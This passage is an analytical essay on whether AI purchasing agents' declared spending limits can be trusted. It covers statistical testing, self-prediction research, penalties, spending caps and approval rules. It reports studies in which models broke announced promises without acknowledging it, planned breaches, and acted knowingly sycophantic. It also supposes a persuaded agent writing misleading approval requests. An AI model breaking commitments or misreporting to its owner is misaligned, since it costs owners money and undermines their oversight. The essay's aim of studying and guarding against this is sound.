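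The other player gets whatever that reply leaves. In the printer example, a seller who picks a script at random gains an extra 60 dollars in 5 per cent of negotiations, or 3 dollars on average. A seller who uses the best script gains it in 41 per cent, or 24.60 dollars on average. Testing is therefore worth up to 21.60 dollars per negotiation to the seller, who can spread the cost over every buyer whose agent runs on the same model. An owner who wants one printer has far less reason to run 200 rehearsals. The seller, whom the agent's limit was supposed to constrain, may therefore have a better estimate of the agent's yield rate than the agent or its owner has.

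That conclusion is an inference from the arithmetic, and no study has tested a rehearsed seller against an agent's own forecast. But the part about self-knowledge has some support. An outside analyst who read a model's record predicted its behaviour better than the model did from the same record. Blandfort and Pawar also combined a model's own predictions about the exact test questions with the measured behaviour of other models. In their development data, the combination did about as well on each test as the better of the two alone. A seller with good records would therefore usually gain little by asking the agent how firm it is.

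The seller's rehearsals have to resemble the real negotiation, though. In the formal model, simulation shows exactly what the other player will do, but rehearsing with a copy of the agent only gives an estimate of how often it does something, under instructions the seller has guessed. Blandfort and Pawar had one model invent scenarios from a short description, ran the model under test through them, and used the results to predict its behaviour on the actual test. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged only +0.14, and it was no better (+0.11) when the scenario writer could see the real test questions. The invented scenarios also provoked the behaviour less strongly, so the predicted rates were 11 points too low on average. Predictions were better for staged blackmail and similar misconduct, with a correlation of +0.56. A seller with his own listing, scripts and past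 negotiations has better material than that scenario writer had, but he could badly misjudge the agent if he rehearses on loosely similar cases.

### Why a firm agent can lose the sale

Schelling described a buyer who binds himself and gets a good price only because the seller believes him. Suppose instead that every buyer sincerely makes the same claim, including those who would later yield. An agent offers 500 dollars for a printer that the seller could sell elsewhere for 450, and says it will go no higher. The seller can accept, or hold out for 560 and risk losing the sale. If the seller holds out, a firm agent walks away, while a yielding one gives in 80 per cent of the time.

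If the claim leaves the probability of firmness at 20.3 per cent, the chance that the agent will pay 560 dollars is 0.797 × 0.8, or about 64 per cent. Holding out is worth 450 + 0.64 × 110, or about 520 dollars, so the seller holds out. If the claim had raised the probability of firmness to 56 per cent, the chance of payment would be about 36 per cent and holding out would be worth 489 dollars, so the seller would take the 500.

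In the first case, a firm agent tells the truth but fails to get the printer, because yielding agents make the same claim just as sincerely and the seller can't tell them apart. A seller who has tested the model knows which kind he is dealing with, so he accepts 500 from the firm agent, which benefits from his knowledge, and holds out for more from the yielding one.

The theory of bargaining between AI systems mostly leaves out honest mistakes about one's own resistance to persuasion. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents that each choose a program, a procedure that sets the agent's demands and can depend on the other agent's program. In one example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise settles for no less than half. Her rule gives no weight to how firm Bob thinks he is.

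DiGiovanni assumes in his model that agents make only fully credible commitments and that neither side has private information. He expects both assumptions to fail in practice, but doubts that this would change which measures against conflict look most promising. Private information is ordinarily something that one side knows about itself and the other doesn't. But when a buyer sincerely states a false limit, the seller may know something about the buyer that the buyer doesn't. It is an open question whether this would alter DiGiovanni's conclusions.

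### Penalties for going over the limit

A buyer can try to make a limit credible by agreeing to forfeit money if he breaks it. Suppose the printer is worth 600 dollars to the agent's owner, and he signs a contract to pay a third party 1,000 dollars if the agent pays more than 500 for it. If the agent bluffed about the limit and then paid 560, the owner would gain 40 dollars on the printer but lose 1,000 under the contract, so the agent would have no reason to bluff.

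A contract that makes an agent's owner forfeit 1,000 dollars if the agent yields doesn't correct the agent's mistaken beliefs about its own firmness. An agent that thinks it will yield with probability *q* expects the contract to cost 1,000*q* dollars. If it believes *q* is zero, it would be just as willing to sign for 10,000. If its true rate is 15 per cent, the 1,000-dollar contract will cost its owner 150 dollars per negotiation on average. Willingness to sign normally separates firm buyers from bluffers, because bluffers expect to pay, but it can't separate firm agents from sincerely mistaken ones, because neither expects to pay.

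The forfeit might still help later, when the agent reads the twentieth message and weighs 60 dollars against 1,000, but only if the agent recognises that it is about to break its limit. If the seller has persuaded it that the extra 60 dollars is a separate handling fee, it will also believe that the penalty doesn't apply.

Models can break commitments without mentioning it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six simple games. In one, diners split a bill equally, so anyone who orders an expensive meal passes most of the cost to the others. The model learned what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its action in private. The models broke their announced promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. An AI judge read the model's reasoning in 20,428 of these cases and scored it from 1, for not mentioning the announcement,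 to 5, for strategic reasoning about the breach. Most of the models usually broke their promises without stating any awareness of it.

The study is only partly relevant to declared limits. The researchers assigned the promises, so the models broke commitments they hadn't chosen to make. Nobody argued with the models, and a model may have considered a promise without mentioning it in its reasoning. Shi and colleagues describe the main pattern as closer to unreflective pursuit of the best payoff than to deliberate deception. This suggests that including a penalty for broken promises in the payoffs could have changed the models' choices, but the games had no such penalty, so the study didn't test this.

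*When Agents Lie* (2026) comes closer to making the distinction that penalties require. The models in its repeated games make their own promises, and a private planning stage shows which breaches they planned. Adding penalties to this design could test whether a fine reduces planned breaches more than unplanned ones, as the reasoning above predicts.

The empty commitments that Tang and colleagues measured are the extreme case. A fine won't make a chatbot without a scheduler send tomorrow's reminder, but it could lead the developer to add a scheduler or stop the chatbot from promising reminders.

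The same holds for an owner who doubts his agent. If 200 trial negotiations cost him 200 dollars and reveal a yield rate of 15 per cent, they pay for themselves by the second negotiation in which he avoids the 1,000-dollar contract. Penalties can therefore reduce sincere error by making checks worth their cost, provided they fall on someone who can check the claim and thinks it might be false. An owner who fully believes his agent expects never to pay the forfeit, so he sees no reason to spend 200 dollars on trials.

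Reputation is a milder penalty. Leskelä warns that a good record at low stakes is weak evidence of how an agent will behave at high stakes, because an agent planning to cheat later has every reason to behave well first. A sincerely mistaken agent has no such plan, so its record fairly reflects how it has responded to the sellers it has met. But higher stakes attract more skilful and persistent sellers, and a record against casual ones may not predict how the agent will respond to them.

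### What the owner does once he believes the claim

A false declared limit is uninformative on its own, but it does harm if the owner acts on it, for instance by removing a rule that payments above 500 dollars need his approval. Under that rule, the agent could agree to 560 dollars and waste only time, because the owner could refuse the payment. Once the rule is gone, the owner loses money whenever the agent gives in and overpays.

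People make a similar mistake about themselves. Across four studies, Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt found in *The Restraint Bias* (2009) that people tend to overestimate their control over impulses such as hunger and drug craving, and that those who do so expose themselves to more temptation. One study followed 55 people from a programme for giving up smoking who had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. According to The Psychologist, those who claimed more control also tended to make less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of smokers. Four months later, those with an inflated sense of control were more likely to have relapsed.

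The smokers' confidence may have led them to skip the precaution that would have protected them. But the finding is a correlation in a small group, and the confident smokers may have differed from the rest in other ways. In an announcement from the Kellogg School of Management, Nordgren suggested that the power of temptation also raises the question of how much oversight business and political leaders need.

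No experiment has tested whether this applies to AI agents. An agent doesn't crave anything, and the overconfident speaker is no longer the person who drops the precaution. But the mechanism requires only that a belief in restraint leads to more exposure, and the added exposure can outweigh a real improvement. Suppose an owner lets his agent run 100 negotiations without approval, and it overpays in 15. A new version yields in only 10 per cent of negotiations but claims that it never yields. Reassured, the owner lets it run 300, and it overpays in 30.

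He may also send a trusted agent to harder sellers. It would then yield in a larger share of its negotiations, as well as conducting more of them, and he would have fewer approval requests to alert him to a problem.

### Promising against the evidence

These calculations all treat "I won't pay more than 500" as a forecast. Some philosophers object to evaluating a resolution that way, and their argument explains why a reasonable speaker might ignore the odds.

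In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine someone who decides to run a marathon. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place in a lottery and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but she can't treat them the same way, because only the running is up to her. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but "I'll run if I run" is not a decision. She should take the difficulty seriously by training hard and avoiding games that might injure her, but she should not turn her decision into an estimate of her own behaviour.

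The two authors also distinguish a reason for dropping out from a mere wish to drop out. Her decision can allow for a sprained ankle, but it makes no allowance for wanting to stay in bed on the day, because that is no reason not to run. In the printer case, proof of the spare drum resembles the sprained ankle, and the seller's twentieth complaint that the agent is being rigid resembles the wish to stay in bed. A sensible resolution allows for the proof but not the complaint, however often agents give way to such complaints.

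In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), Marušić makes the same case for promises as he did for the smoker's resolution. He argues that our reasons for doing something that is up to us help determine whether we may rationally believe that we will do it. In *A crisis of commitment* (2015), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, he holds that a person can rationally make a commitment without being able to predict that they will keep it. He also discusses promises that invite others to rely on them.

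If this is right, an agent that knows it has overpaid in 15 per cent of past negotiations may still sincerely resolve never to overpay again. That defends the agent but doesn't help its owner predict what it will do. Marušić and Schwenkler grant that a 20 per cent chance of failure prevents the runner from knowing that she will run, and that no bookmaker will think as she does. The owner, like the smoker's doctor, has to go by the odds. In his paper on the smoker who resolves to quit, Marušić mentions the risk that a promise will mislead the person who receives it, but sets it aside as a separate problem.

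In the 3:AM interview, he draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that there is something wrong with looking at other people as objects of prediction. A wife who consults divorce statistics before believing her husband's vow may well be failing him in some way. But we would need a further argument to show that an owner owes the same trust to a purchasing agent, and the seller surely doesn't owe it. Even if the wife owes her husband trust, that doesn't change the chance that he will let her down.

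A resolution could also help the listener by making success more likely. If agents that firmly resolve to keep a limit do keep it more often, and only those agents say so, the statement is good evidence after all. But the owner then has to apply Bayes' rule again and ask which agents make the claim. The marathon runner also has months to act on her decision. An agent that starts its next session with no trace of its resolution can't prepare, so keeping the limit is less up to the agent.

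A more modest promise doesn't solve the owner's problem either. *Promising to Try* discusses another of Marušić's cases, in which someone whose partner is leaving for a war considers promising to wait, knowing that people often break such promises. One might promise only to try, which Marušić considers defective. Whether or not such a promise has merit between partners, an agent that says "I'll try to stay under 500 dollars" might yield to persuasion 1 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. The agent is less likely to have said something false, but the owner still doesn't know how often it will yield.

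Other philosophers think the separation between deciding and predicting has gone too far. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, agrees that they are different, because evidence about what you will do doesn't settle whether to do it. If neuroscientists implanted a chip that will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime, you could be certain that you will walk, but you would still have to make the decision. But she denies that you must forget the prediction to decide. People sensibly consider whether they are likely to choke under pressure or forget a password. A woman can also trust a friend's prediction that she will adopt a child while still making up her mind. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on using predictions about yourself when deciding.

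On this view, the owner can show the agent its record without undermining its resolve. An agent that has read that it usually overpays after the tenth message could decide to consult him at the ninth. In Hieronymi's main examples, people expect to do what they think they should, so the examples don't show how well this works when the record is bad. Marušić and Schwenkler would also find it incoherent for the agent to announce that it will stay at 500 dollars but has a 15 per cent chance of not doing so. The owner can avoid this problem by accepting the 500 dollars as the agent's decision and getting the 15 per cent estimate from someone who has run the negotiations.

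## Testing, training and outside enforcement as substitutes for the model's word

An owner who relies on trial negotiations has to decide how many to run. Suppose he rewrites the purchasing agent's instructions, and in 300 trials the new version never pays more than 500 dollars. This result limits how high its yield rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove the rate is zero.

### What 300 clean trials support

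An agent with yield rate *p* gets through *n* independent negotiations without yielding with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, it gets through 300 of them about 4.9 per cent of the time, and an agent with a higher rate does so less often. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 300 clean trials therefore support a yield rate of at most 1 per cent. For other numbers of trials, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

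*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general formula, −log(α)/*n*, where α is the accepted risk of error. At 99 per cent confidence the limit is about 4.6/*n*, or about 1.5 per cent for the same 300 trials.

The owner can now replace "No argument will make me pay more than 500 dollars" with a claim he has evidence for: "In 300 trial negotiations of up to twenty messages each, with sellers who had no new evidence, this agent never paid more than 500 dollars for a printer. With 95 per cent confidence, it overpays in at most 1 per cent of negotiations with sellers like these." This evidence does not depend on the agent's self-knowledge. For the original agent, which overpaid in 30 of 200 trials, the corresponding limit is about 20 per cent.

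No number of trials can show that no argument would persuade the model, and even modest claims can require many trials. If a seller gets twenty attempts, the model's yield rate must be at most about 0.26 per cent to keep the overall risk to 5 per cent, and showing this takes roughly 1,170 trials without a yield. One yield in 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

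The limit is also an average over the sellers in the test. If the sellers used ten sales scripts, 30 times each, the agent has only 30 clean trials for any one script, so the limit against a seller who uses only that script is about 10 per cent. Showing that the agent yields to each script at most 1 per cent of the time would take about 3,000 trials.

### When to stop, and what restarts the count

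The rule of three assumes that the owner chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose he tries five versions of the instructions, each with a true yield rate of 1 per cent, runs 300 trials on each and keeps any version that never yields. The chance that at least one passes is about 22 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a single version. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to AI agents, notes that the 95 per cent confidence level is only approximate if testers check the count after every conversation and stop when they like the result.

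Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that lets testers stop whenever they want. It works like a gambler betting that a failure rate is below some value *u*. In the simplest version, the gambler starts with one dollar, and each trial multiplies his money by

1 + (*u* − *x*)

where *x* is 1 if the agent yields and 0 if it doesn't. With *u* at 1 per cent, a clean negotiation multiplies his money by 1.01 and a yield multiplies it by 0.01. If the agent's yield rate is really 1 per cent or more, his money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. The owner can therefore look after every negotiation and stop once the gambler has 20 dollars. With no yields that takes 302 negotiations, hardly more than the rule of three requires. A single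 yield would take about 463 further clean negotiations to make up, so Li and colleagues also include smaller bets, which lose less when the agent fails.

Li and colleagues designed their method to bound the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure testers haven't seen. A simpler estimate of this chance, the Good–Turing estimator, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. Suppose the original agent yielded in 30 of 200 negotiations, 20 times to flattery, 7 times to an invented rival buyer, and 3 times to arguments that each worked once. The estimate is then 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. Even if the owner fixes every weakness found so far, about one negotiation in 67 may reveal a new one. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues' method gave tighter limits than those based on the Good–Turing estimate.

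The test's guarantee covers new arguments only if they come from the same population of sellers as the test, or from one that differs from it in a known way. It doesn't cover a seller who studies the agent and devises an argument that no test seller would have used. *Bellman Language Models* advises restarting the count when the mix of tasks changes, and the count should also restart when the mix of sellers changes.

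The 300 trials don't count toward an updated model, because they were run on a different system. The owner can reuse his test sellers to rerun the negotiations with the new version without redesigning the test. Until he does, he can accurately claim only that the previous version passed.

### Better questions and corrected answers

When trials are impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using a similar model's measured behaviour or asking the model about AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general predicts behaviour about as well as asking about "you", and with less bias.

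The wording of the general question affects how well models' answers predict their behaviour. In the development data, answers correlated with behaviour at +0.19 when the situation was described to the model as "you" and only the final question was about AI agents in general. The correlation fell to +0.06 when the researchers also put the description in the third person. The owner could therefore write "You are buying a used printer, and the seller keeps pressing you to pay more", and then ask how many of 100 capable AI agents in exactly that situation would pay more than 500 dollars.

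Results from similar models predict some of a model's behaviours very well and others not at all. The correlation between a model's behaviour and the average for the other models was +0.89 for picking wrong answers that earn points, but −0.09 for giving in to an airline customer.

The owner can also correct the agent's forecasts if he has a record of how earlier ones turned out. Suppose the agent forecast a 2 per cent chance of overpaying each of 200 past sellers and overpaid 20 of them. For another 100 sellers, it forecast 10 per cent and overpaid 25. The owner should then read "2 per cent" as 10 per cent and "10 per cent" as 25 per cent. This recalibration works because the agent gave higher figures for riskier sellers. If it had forecast zero for all 300, the corrected forecast would be 15 per cent for every seller, which is the yield rate the owner had already measured.

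Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured overconfidence and discrimination separately, though for ability rather than persuadability. They asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Discrimination is the chance that a task the model solves got a higher forecast than one it fails. Recalibration can remove overconfidence, but it can't improve discrimination because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. Every model was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance, so their forecasts were informative enough to be worth recalibrating.

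Showing models their own failures was less reliable than correcting their forecasts from outside. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure. They picked tasks so that each model could do about half, and kept earlier results in the conversation. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and earned more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing.

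These models are now old, but the result suggests that an agent's behavior can improve more than its description of itself. A purchasing agent that has seen its own overpayments might start referring doubtful offers to its owner while still claiming to resist persuasion. Asking the agent again partway through a task may not help either. On long software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

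### Letting the model run a copy of itself

A model asked what it would do in some situation can run a copy of itself in that situation instead of imagining it, as a person would have to. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and asked what the models would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender. They could check the answers by removing those details and asking again.

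When GPT-4.1 was given race and gender but tried to answer as if it hadn't been, its answers moved further from those it gave without that information. The researchers measured each decision by the log odds of "yes" over "no". With race and gender included, the model's answers differed from its uninformed ones by 3.85 on average. The difference rose to 9.24 when it tried to answer as if it were uninformed. When the researchers gave it the answer of a copy that hadn't received the information, it mostly followed the copy, and the difference fell below 3.85.

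A second experiment is closer to persuasion. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, for example between flatmates over cleaning, and gave the models both sides' accounts in full, varying only the order of the accounts and which one the user labelled as "my side". Both models strongly favoured the user, and asking them to ignore the label did not remove the bias. They were much less biased when given the verdict of a copy of the same model that had been given the two sides labelled only with random letters. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 79 per cent of cases and Qwen in 85 per cent.

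GPT-4.1 followed the copy more often when the verdict favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it didn't (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the words "my side" were still in the model's input and may have kept influencing its answers without any intent to please the user.

The purchasing agent could use a copy in the same way at the seller's nineteenth message. The copy would see the offer of 560 dollars and any documents, but not the complaints about rigidity or the talk of another buyer. If the copy approves the price because of the spare drum, the agent probably has a good reason to pay. If the copy refuses, the agent is probably responding to pressure.

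However, if a persuaded agent decides what the copy sees, it may pass on the seller's view of what matters. Even in the simpler hiring and loan cases, GPT-4.1, when told to ignore race and gender, left gendered pronouns in a third of its messages to the copy. In the disputes, the models seldom consulted a copy without help and often told it too little, so the researchers supplied the copy's verdicts themselves.

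The invented scenarios that Blandfort and Pawar used predicted behaviour much less well (+0.14 on average), but the two studies used different kinds of prompt. Christian and Mazor removed a few words from an existing prompt, so the edited copy tested exactly what they wanted to know, while Blandfort and Pawar had to make up the whole situation. Running invented scenarios predicted behaviour better than asking the model on the pushback test (+0.29 against +0.03), but failed to predict it for the airline customer (−0.05) and for wrong answers that earn points (−0.15).

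Testing copies of the agent is therefore more useful during a negotiation than before it. Before the first message, the agent has to invent all the seller's messages. By the nineteenth message, it can give the real conversation to 100 copies and count how many agree to 560 dollars in their next reply. If seven do, the risk of yielding at that message is about 7 per cent. This requires 100 extra replies and adds some delay, and nobody has tested it in a long negotiation.

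### Training a model on its own record

Training an agent to describe itself accurately is difficult because the same network produces the description and the behaviour, so training one can change the other. Suppose the agent overpays in 15 per cent of negotiations, and its developer trains it to say so. The training also changes how it bargains, and it now overpays in 22 per cent. Training it to say "22 per cent" may change its behaviour again. The process settles only if training the agent to state its current rate no longer changes that rate.

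Blandfort and Pawar measured this in four models. They used a tendency to say "yes" regardless of content, measured as how much more often a model claims a behaviour when claiming it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This tendency differs a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants doesn't help much in predicting it. After training each model on its own record, they measured its behaviour again. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with its behaviour on 40 categories of question left out of the training.

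| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so it came close to a fixed point in one round. The problem is clearest in Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed the most, also partly describes its old behaviour, but the published figures show that its predictions fitted its new behaviour better.

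The training did little to improve predictions about yielding. On the pushback test, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma and from zero to −0.24 for Llama, but rose from +0.06 to +0.29 for DeepSeek. A developer who trained an agent on one kind of record could not assume that it had learned anything about how it responds to pressure.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to describe how an answer would change if someone removed one element of the prompt. In one task the element was a hint, such as "Hint: A", attached to a multiple-choice question, so the model was in effect learning to report when a user's suggestion had swayed it. The researchers took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training and never updated them.

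The main model, Qwen3-8B, nevertheless learned to explain its current behaviour better than the behaviour it had trained on. Where the two differed, its explanations matched its current behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for the hints and 63 per cent for a harder task about refusing requests. Its explanations also changed when other training changed its behaviour, including training on warm, empathetic replies that makes models more sycophantic.

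This worked only under certain conditions. While teaching the explanations, the researchers also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In another test, they varied the share of training explanations that agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70 per cent agreed and disappeared at 60 per cent or below.

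The two studies' results don't conflict. Blandfort and Pawar don't describe a penalty for changing behaviour, and Guo and colleagues also got models that described their past selves when they used none. The results do show that a fixed record need not leave a model with an outdated self-description, so this kind of training risks the fixed-point problem but doesn't always cause it.

Guo and colleagues' more hopeful result doesn't show that a model can learn its yield rate either. Their models explained the effect of one element on one answer. When the researchers altered the network's activations, changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too (a correlation of 0.89), so the explanation probably drew on the same computation as the answer. A yield rate over many negotiations doesn't come from a single computation. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict features of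 single replies, and its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

The purchasing agent might therefore learn to say "I would not have offered 560 dollars without the remark about another buyer" before it could learn to say "I overpay in 15 per cent of negotiations". The first statement would still help an owner review a payment. Researchers could test whether the second is possible by training an agent to state how often it gives in, with a penalty for changing its behaviour. They could then train it separately to give in less often and check whether the rate it states also falls.

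### Spending caps and approvals

The owner can also enforce the limit outside the agent. If the payment system rejects any transfer above 500 dollars, the agent can't make a larger one even if the seller convinces it to. Alternatively, the system can require the owner to approve such transfers. Either safeguard works only if the agent can't change the setting.

Leskelä suggests three criteria for methods of making commitments between AI systems: whether the method can express a wide range of commitments, whether it depends on a particular kind of AI, and whether its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. A spending cap does well on the last two because it works the same way after a model update, when test results and training may no longer apply, and takes few resources to run. It does badly on the first because a payment system can check an amount and a recipient but not whether an argument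 was good.

A hard cap would therefore stop the agent from buying the printer with the spare drum for 560 dollars, even though buying the printer for 500 and the drum separately would cost 30 dollars more. An approval rule would let the owner accept that offer, but he would have to spend time reviewing requests. If each review takes 5 dollars' worth of his time and each overpayment would waste 60 dollars, the rule is worthwhile when more than one request in twelve would have been an overpayment. The owner can use the agent's measured record to check whether the rate is that high.

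Requiring approval also means that the owner, rather than the agent, has to be persuaded. An agent that the seller has won over may write a convincing request and leave out the offer's weak points. The owner should therefore see the seller's offer and documents as well as the agent's summary. If he approves everything without reading it, the limit again depends on the agent's ability to resist persuasion.

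A cap has to match what the owner wants to limit. It should apply to the whole purchase, so that the seller can't get around it by adding a separate handling fee. Even then, the seller can keep the price at 500 and talk the agent into giving up the warranty or accepting a worn-out part. The owner could restrict those terms too, but each added rule blocks some good deals, and the seller can still try to change other terms.

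A spending cap can also convince the seller, who has no reason to believe the agent's word. Leskelä describes an arbitrator, a more capable system that checks whether an agent's commitments are genuine but doesn't punish anyone for breaking them. She doubts that it would always be worth its cost. A cap is much easier to verify, since a payment provider could confirm the account's 500-dollar limit without inspecting the agent. A seller who trusts the provider has nothing to gain by persuading the agent to pay more. An approval rule is less convincing, because the seller may still hope that the owner will say yes.

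Blocking payments can't enforce all of the owner's limits. He may want the agent to keep his budget secret, to resist being persuaded that the printer is worth 560 dollars, or to avoid recommending a bad offer to him. A filter can search outgoing messages for the budget figure, but the agent could still reveal the approximate amount by saying that 560 is "only a little over". No outside rule can stop the agent from changing its opinion.
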